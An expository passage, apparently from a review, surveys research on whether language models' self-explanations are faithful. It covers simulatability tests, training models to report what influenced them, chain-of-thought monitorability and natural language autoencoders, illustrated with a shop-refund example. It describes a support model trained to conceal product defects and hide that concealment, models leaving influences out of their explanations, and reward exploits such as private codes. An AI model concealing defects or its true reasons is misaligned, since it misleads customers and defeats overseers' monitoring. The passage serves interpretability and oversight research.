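Results from this kind of test conflict. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found an advantage for the target model, although Karvonen and colleagues note that it did not appear with planted hints. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports an advantage for all three kinds of explanation it studied, even over more capable models. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about one of the two, repeated this for the other, and found no advantage for the target in either case. They are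 uncertain why their results differ from those of the 2025 paper, which used the same two models. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more training data when the behaviours are so varied.

Some apparent self-knowledge did not require access to a model's internals. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. When random relabelling removed the connection between the labels and the input's meaning, the models did barely better than always guessing the most common label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a similar result by Song and colleagues, in which a model seemed to report its own sampling temperature, but a different model could infer it equally well from the same prompt and text. Song and colleagues also compared models' stated judgments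 about grammar with the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Singh and colleagues add that privileged access wouldn't by itself show that a model introspects in the strong sense, which requires it to represent its own internal states as such. A model might predict its behaviour well just by running through what it would do, and that would be enough for the shop's purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, and it means a small advantage for a model's own explanations is weak evidence that the model observed its own reasoning.

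### Choosing the related inputs

A tester can make an explanation look better or worse by choosing different follow-up questions. When Mayne and colleagues let the related records differ from the original in up to three or five features, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as more features differed. Predicting answers to more distant questions also requires knowledge from outside the explanation. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model generates the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which was irrelevant to the original explanation.

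Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of writing follow-ups to yes-or-no factual questions. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. Replacing a key term in the original question with a related one usually produced the largest gains for the weaker judge, while changing a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", was among the best choices for the stronger one.

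Part of the improvement may come from explanations making the judges more willing to guess, rather than from better understanding. The judges could decide that the original answer didn't allow a prediction, and on one type of follow-up, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance.

In conversation, the tester must also decide what the observer should predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives the example of a reader who is told that a news summary "should include the key event". The reader can predict that a summary about the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not its exact wording. In the refund case, the observer should predict whether the assistant grants the refund or, better, how often it does. If the assistant grants 55 percent of refunds in some situation,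 even a perfect explanation can't make predictions of individual decisions more than 55 percent accurate.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A model acting as a simulator may solve the original task instead of predicting the system's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined this with text classifiers that sort biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment, and short texts by topic or emotion. Four language models with at most 15 billion parameters acted as simulators, without writing any reasoning. In the fullest version of the test, a simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts.

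The classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task description and the class names, so they must have made at least 40 percent of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it. Adding explanations changed scores little. Descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts helped most, generally raising scores by one to three points with three of the simulators. Explanations tended to lower the scores of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

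Results on film reviews most clearly suggested that simulators were judging the sentiment themselves instead of using the explanations to predict the classifier's output. Given only the task description, every simulator matched the correct sentiment more than 90 percent of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, simulators agreed with the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

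One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator can't solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations for revealing which class each label stands for. They invented an explanation that does only this, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real concept-based method.

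Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that simulators ignored the explanations. The simulators were small, and the tasks were familiar ones that they could solve themselves. If a simulator bypasses the explanation and solves the task itself, its accuracy is inflated both with and without the explanation, so the bypass doesn't create a normalized gain. It's more likely to hide one, because a simulator that ignores a good explanation can't benefit from it. A positive gain is therefore still informative, but a gain of zero may be due to the simulator rather than the explanation.

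The paper recommends these controls:

- Include many cases in which the system makes mistakes, since knowledge of the correct answer won't predict those.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, to check that the scoring doesn't reward it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of the effect as well as its significance.
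- Prefer new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from what they already know.

The first of these is the most useful for the shop. A simulator given the returns policy will predict every decision that follows it, regardless of the explanation. The test should therefore include plenty of cases with a working kettle and a promise, where the assistant pays despite the policy. The shop could also swap explanations between conversations that ended in the same decision. If the swapped explanations help the simulator just as much, the gain doesn't come from anything specific to the conversation.

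### Correct predictions from a wrong account

Mayne and colleagues start from the reasonable principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. They acknowledge that better predictions alone don't confirm that the explanation contains the model's true criteria.

Suppose the shop's staff promise a refund to every customer with a faulty item and to nobody else. In the shop's records, the fault and the promise always occur together, so "because the kettle is faulty" predicts the assistant's decisions as well as "because a colleague promised", even if only the promise matters. Drawing related inputs from real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, keeps them realistic but also preserves such correlations. To tell the two explanations apart, the shop needs an edited conversation that its records don't contain, such as one where a colleague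 promises a refund for a working kettle.

An explanation can predict every decision the assistant makes without showing how the assistant reaches it. The assistant might compare the message with each clause of the policy, or it might recognise a type of complaint that usually ended in a refund in its training data. If both methods gave the same decisions, "I refund faulty goods" would predict them equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test, and exclude claims about internal computation. Predictions are enough for a shop that wants to know which conversations to pass to a person, but an engineer who wants to change how the assistant reaches its decisions also needs to know which computation produces them.

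## Training a system to report its reasons accurately

Nobody can write down the true reason for the assistant's refund, so the shop has no correct explanations to train it on. Explanations written by staff wouldn't help, because they would justify the refund by citing the policy. But the shop can run the assistant with and without one piece of the context, see whether the decision changes, and train the assistant to report the result.

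### Labels from paired runs

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, built a training method called CREDIT on this idea. Their models answered single factual questions, mostly trivia, that came with outside information pointing to a particular answer. One example is a user's remark that the answer is probably X. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none". The training has five steps:

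1. Have the model answer with the information present.
2. Have it answer the bare question four times.
3. Label the information influential if the first answer agrees with it and at most one of the four others does. Label it non-influential if the first answer disagrees with it or at least three of the others agree. Discard the remaining cases.
4. Rewrite only the closing line to match the label. For an influential suggestion, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it".
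5. Train the model on the edited replies.

Four samples would be rather few for the refund case. In the invented results above, the assistant still gives a refund 35 percent of the time without the promise. For a conversation that ended in a refund, the rule would therefore have a 56 percent chance of labeling the promise influential, a 31 percent chance of discarding the case and a 13 percent chance of labeling the promise non-influential. The trivia labels were more stable. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 97 to 98 percent of them would stay the same with fresh samples.

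The rule removes one cause at a time, so it can also miss two causes when either would produce the same response without the other. The assistant would then learn to report that it relied on neither.

### How often the information mattered

Most of the outside information made no difference to the models' answers. On 500 trivia questions, user suggestions influenced 21 percent of scored cases for Qwen3-8B and 15 percent for Qwen3-14B, but 54 percent for a small DeepSeek model. On a larger set that included common misconceptions, suggestions influenced about 4 to 12 percent of replies from eleven frontier models.

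With shares this low, a model that always wrote "none" would usually be right. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of case equal weight:

BA = ½ [P(names it | influential) + P(does not name it | non-influential)]

A model that always names the information, never names it, or guesses would score 0.50. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 named only 10 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of the suggestions that had changed its own answer, but also 65 percent of those that hadn't.

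CREDIT trained models on four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training, including on three kinds of information that were not used in training.

| Information | In training? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
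| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
| Tag in the question's metadata | No | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| Suggestion from a self-described expert | No | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

These scores are somewhat inflated, because any reader could score 0.76 to 0.89 by crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where that rule is no better than chance. On this test, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned to do more than check whether the answer matches the suggestion. A control trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50. The model's accuracy on the questions themselves barely changed.

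The training transfers to new kinds of information, but unevenly. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the metadata tag and the claim of expertise, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Reporting of notes in the system prompt, where a shop would put its own instructions, hardly improved. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name a user's suggestion or nothing. A shop that wants its assistant to report colleagues' promises should probably include promises in the training.

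### Why the reinforcement-learning comparison stayed near chance

Zhou and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, with a reward of 1 when the closing line matched the label and 0 otherwise. The trained model named 2 percent of influential suggestions and almost no others, for a balanced accuracy of (0.02 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.51.

About 79 percent of the replies sampled in training were not influenced by a suggestion, so a model that always wrote "none" would collect 79 percent of the reward. The model also had few chances to discover anything better. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each prompt (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the model named influential suggestions only 2 to 5 percent of the time. Even if a suggestion influenced all eight replies, there would be a roughly 66 to 85 percent chance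 that none of them named it. All eight would then score zero, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

The reward applied to the whole reply, so the model could also earn it by ignoring the suggestion, which made the case non-influential and "none" the correct report. The accuracy of the sampled answers rose from 0.63 to 0.79 during training, which is consistent with the model learning to ignore suggestions. An assistant trained this way might become less suggestible without learning to report what influences it.

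### Rewarding the explanation alone

The reward came from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026). Half of that paper's training examples were influential, so any fixed strategy earned an average reward of 0.5. The model had already made its decision when it wrote the explanation, and the reward acted only on the explanation. The comparison left out these precautions, so Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original method.

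Cheah and colleagues inserted either a random word, such as "tutorially", or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into multiple-choice questions. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the model's decision, M be 1 if the explanation mentioned it, and each be 0 otherwise. The reward was

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The table gives the correlation between I and M over whole datasets, a version of the measure that Siegel and colleagues developed. The new datasets contain common-sense and multi-step questions that the models were not trained on.

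| Model and insertion | Test questions, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. The paper claims that the method also generalizes well to new datasets. This is true for Qwen3-8B with hints and partly true for Llama with hints, but unsupported for random words.

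Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was weaker still. The paper highlights a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, but its text and table differ on which kind was used for training and which for testing. According to the table, Llama was trained on hints and tested on random words, where its correlation before training was 0.048. In the other three combinations, the correlation rose by at most 0.02.

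Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the training lowered task accuracy. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. The influence labels came from the model as it was before training. Its decisions may have drifted towards those labels, in which case part of the gain reflects changed decisions rather than better reporting.

Both papers found that a model can identify an influence on its decision without disclosing it to the reader. Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose above 0.5, but the models still tended to leave influential insertions out of their explanations. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning text. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning text but stayed at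 0.50 in the final answer. If the customer sees only the final answer, the model should be trained to disclose influences there.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another approach needs no labels. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward reasoning text for being informative about the output. The quantity is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the context X. To estimate it, they sample n pairs of reasoning and output from one context, then check how probable each output is under its own reasoning and under all n reasoning texts. Bakker and Anwar write the reward for pair i as

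r_i = (1/|o_i|) [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the output's length in tokens.

Suppose the assistant writes four reasoning texts in the refund case and its output is a single word, "refund" or "refuse". Two of the texts make "refund" 90 percent likely and two make it 10 percent likely, so the average is 50 percent. If the assistant outputs "refund" after one of the first two texts, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four texts read "Checking the returns policy" and leave the probability of "refund" at 70 percent, the reward is zero.

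The reward does not depend on which part of the context mattered, because the promise is present in all four samples. "The kettle is faulty, so I'll refund it" and "A colleague promised, so I'll refund it" receive the same reward if they make the refund equally likely. Anwar and colleagues also prove that information about the reply is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to help a monitor. For example, the reasoning might reveal that the reply will be friendly, but not whether it will grant the refund.

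A model could also exploit the reward by inventing a private code or by copying its answer into the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar discourage private codes by penalising the model if the outputs that follow a given reasoning text change. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative texts, so that the model can't gain much by improving texts that are already informative. When they deleted copied answers from the reasoning, monitors did almost as well as before.

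One of their tests is unusually close to the refund case. It used a customer-support model previously trained to conceal product defects and to hide that it was doing so. Before the new training, the model denied the defect in 55.6 percent of replies about defective products, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5 percent of those denials. Afterward, the model denied the defect in 24.5 percent of such replies, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the denials. The new training therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as making its reasoning more revealing.

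Bakker and Anwar also cut the reasoning short to see whether the output depended on it. The dependence increased on the customer-support and coding tasks but not on the safety benchmarks. They want the reasoning to indicate what the model will do, not to describe its computation completely.

### Guiding explanations with highlighted words

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces G-TEx, a method that steers the explanation towards input words that seem to have mattered. It first trains a model to give only the answer and uses that model's attention weights to pick out the most important words. It then links those words in a graph. A second model, with an added layer that passes information along the links, learns to produce both the answer and the explanation.

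Yuan and colleagues used Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test to evaluate G-TEx on two older models, T5 and BART. On ComVE, a common-sense task, the share of all examples with an unfaithful explanation fell from 70.5 to 58.3 percent for BART. This is the paper's largest improvement, but most of it came from predictions changing less often after the insertion. Among examples where the prediction changed, the share whose explanation omitted the inserted text fell only from 91.1 to 87.9 percent. Had predictions changed as often as before, the overall figure would have fallen by about 2.5 points instead of 12.

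On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the explanations themselves improved more. With the best kind of highlight, the share of T5's changed predictions whose explanations had an omission fell from 47.7 to 33.3 percent.

The highlighted words also come from a different model than the one that writes the explanation, and the two may not rely on the same words. Sun, a co-author, later concluded that the benefit can depend on the model and the task, and that current highlighting methods don't necessarily reveal where an answer came from.

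### Does the training improve only a proxy?

A sceptic could object that all these methods teach a model to do well on a test, and that its explanations may match its internal computation no better than before. The objection is correct about what the training rewards. The promise could have worked as a binding commitment or as a sign of what the customer expected. If the decisions are the same in both cases, paired runs give the same labels, so the training can't favour the true explanation. The objection is weaker against claims about the context, as Parcalabescu and Frank's was, because the labels measure those claims directly, if noisily.

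The more serious worry is that the model learns which information usually influences answers, and reports that instead of what influenced the particular answer it gave. CREDIT gives mixed evidence on this. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. The statement therefore added information, but much of the influence could be predicted without it. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model introspects.

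In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure also improves its scores on others. They used three small models and multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several reasoning texts, scored them on one measure, and trained the model on the best-scoring text, either alone or in contrast with the worst. Four of the measures edit the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or adding a mistake. Another edits the model's weights to remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step and tests whether the answer changes.

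Training on one text-editing measure improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with about 72 expected by chance, but training models to react to added mistakes made them less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the text-editing measures also improved the weight-editing measure in 40 of 48 cases, though the largest average gain was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on one dataset and stayed about level on the other.

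These results count against the strongest form of the objection, since the improvement extends beyond the measure used in training, but they don't settle the matter. Sun and colleagues stress that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists. The weight-editing test also covers only knowledge that the reasoning states, so it would miss a promise that the reasoning never mentions.

Several held-out tests would be more decisive for the shop:

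- **Use cases that an outsider can't easily predict.** Find conversations in which similar promises sometimes decide the refund and sometimes don't, then check, as in Binder and colleagues' test of self-knowledge, whether a second model trained on the same labels reports the assistant's reasons equally well.
- **Change the assistant after the explanation training.** Retrain its decisions so that it ignores promises, without training its explanations again. Reports that track its current behaviour should stop crediting promises, while a memorised habit would persist.
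- **Predict new decisions.** Check whether the trained explanations raise the normalized simulatability gain on kinds of conversation that the training left out.
- **Change the activations and leave the text alone.** Suppress the internal trace of the promise while the customer's message stays the same. If the refunds fall, the reports should stop crediting the promise too.

Only the last of these directly tests whether the reported reasons match the system's internal computation. It is also the hardest to run, because the engineer must first find where the activations encode the promise.

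## Putting internal activations into words

An engineer can't tell from the raw activations whether the assistant's network represents the promise. One option is to give an activation to a second language model, called an activation verbalizer, which describes it in text.

Unlike a self-explanation, the verbalizer's description does not depend on what the assistant would say about itself. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it can write fluent sentences that have no basis in the activation.

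### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the customer relying on a promise?", and answers in words. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes two sources of training questions with known answers. The first is existing labelled datasets, which supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. The second is unlabelled text, where the oracle learns to predict what comes just before or after the token that the activation came from. The paper reports that trained oracles can recover facts a model learned in fine-tuning, even when the input text does not contain them.

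The wording of a question can bias the oracle's answer. If an engineer asks about a promise, the oracle may confirm that there was one because it sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction, though they had trained these oracles on only one narrow set of questions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes to the training, including supplying activations from more layers, but the oracles became easier to use and only marginally more capable.

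### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that doesn't require asking questions about an activation. One network, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover it from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). If the recovered activation is close to the original, the description must have contained enough information to approximate it.

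Both networks start as copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.

At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never encountered an activation in place of a token. A warm start deals with this:

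1. Cut passages of text off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token of each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to write the summary when given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation when given the summary.

Joint training then continues without summaries. For each activation h, the verbalizer samples descriptions z, and the reconstructor R turns each one back into a list of numbers. The two networks learn to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

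Loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

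FVE = 1 − Loss / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. The warm start usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. These figures measure the distance between lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of the statements in the descriptions are true.

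The descriptions also became more informative during joint training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions about the text, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### English messages, Russian replies

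Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a conversation in which the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. These descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

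They then counted the language names in the descriptions of five conversations whose replies had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions consistently mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages indiscriminately would not have produced this pattern.

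Because the references came so early and persisted, the researchers suspected faulty training data, in which users' messages had been translated into English but the responses had not. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's supposed language. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

The descriptions alone would not have established the cause, but they gave the researchers a specific guess to check against the training data. Retraining the model without those pairs would be a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle.

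In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the things mentioned in an activation's description affect the model's reply. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model ended its second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

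The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction Δ:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They added this direction to the model's real activation at that one position, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in Opus 4.6.

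Adding a direction derived from the word "mouse" might make that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, odd answers became much more common. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

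Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice. They argue that the experiment doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, since all three could respond in the same way.

An engineer could run a similar test on the refund case by changing "staff promised a refund" to "staff promised nothing" in the description. If refunds fell while the customer's message stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model uses something close to what the description names.

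### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For the rhyming prompt in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might identify the subject correctly but name a king the passage never mentions. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) put the accuracy of these descriptions at 64 percent for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for other details.

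Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. Similarly, in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that for oracles that write free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best-calibrated of the confidence measures they compared. But repeated answers can still be wrong. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) used an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, and it kept giving 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

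The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training for the Claude models but rose in smaller models. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that false or unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in three open models. They then tested Anthropic's four released NLAs. One language model, given only the descriptions, answered questions about the text and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another checked every claim against the text.

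| Target model | Questions about the text correct | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very informative even when most of its claims are wrong. The last column is a harsh measure, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it, even if it is true of the activation. Still, a supervisor who read only one description in the refund case should trust "customer service, approval likely" much more than an invented name for the colleague.

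### Why training tolerates false claims

The loss rewards a description for helping the reconstructor and penalizes a false claim only if it makes the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reversed claims instead of deleting them and found that the reconstruction in one released NLA detectably depended on only about 2 percent of the prominent specific claims.

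Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by changing Claude's summaries. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, joint training eliminated the sentence within 100 rounds, since it was the same for every activation and used up limited space. When Claude wrote deliberately false summaries, training did not correct them. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible. The false summaries still usually quoted the final word correctly, which probably helped the reconstructor. An NLA whose warm start used only the summaries' last paragraph, about the final token, reached 0.67.

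Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness. If activations all have length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that could have produced that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows the options to east and west is informative, but the average of those two is still zero, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing.

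Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy leaves both north and east possible, a description that rules out north now helps the reconstructor and earns the verbalizer a reward. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness, while false claims and writing defects grew less than with the original method. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove the cause, because it still rewards accurate prediction of activations rather than true statements.

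### Copying nearby text

A description may also be true only because it paraphrases recent words. The activation contains information about those words, so a verbalizer could recover them without detecting anything about how the model processes them. In the refund case, "a colleague promised a refund" could just repeat the customer's message.

Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for the oracles they tested involved identifying nearby words. To separate the effect of the text from that of the internal state, they gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either kind of problem. Each phrase was worded identically in both contexts, but the model's internal state should have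 differed. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about missing information for both contexts.

Evidence from NLAs shows that text inversion can't be the whole explanation. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models trained separately to hint at a secret word without saying it. It compared three versions of each of four original models, with the secrets "moon", "ship" and "snow", on the same prompts. The descriptions named a version's own secret at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another version's secret at no more than 2.8 percent. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

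In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations arithmetically, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions of the combined activation named the expected fourth word, here "queen", 80 to 87 percent of the time, though that word was not in any of the inputs.

Both experiments show that a verbalizer can go beyond nearby text, but not that it usually does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from 12 positions. A verbalizer could therefore get most of the reconstruction score by copying text.

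### Knowledge shared with the target

A verbalizer made from a copy of the target model starts with the same general knowledge. If the target learned in training that support agents honour colleagues' promises, the verbalizer probably has that knowledge too, and could mention it without reading it from the activation.

Jakkli and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked an oracle whether Qwen models were withholding information on topics censored in China. The oracle's answers looked revealing, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle's training seems to have made the model censor itself less.

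Sharing weights with the model it reads can also cause an oracle to miss information. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that an oracle trained on top of a model that hides a secret word rarely recovered that model's own word.

To check for shared knowledge, the engineer can give the verbalizer an activation from an unrelated conversation, and give the transcript to a copy of the model without access to activations. If either test produces the same statement about promises, the original description is weak evidence about what happened in the refund case.

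### Identifying a state without explaining its effect

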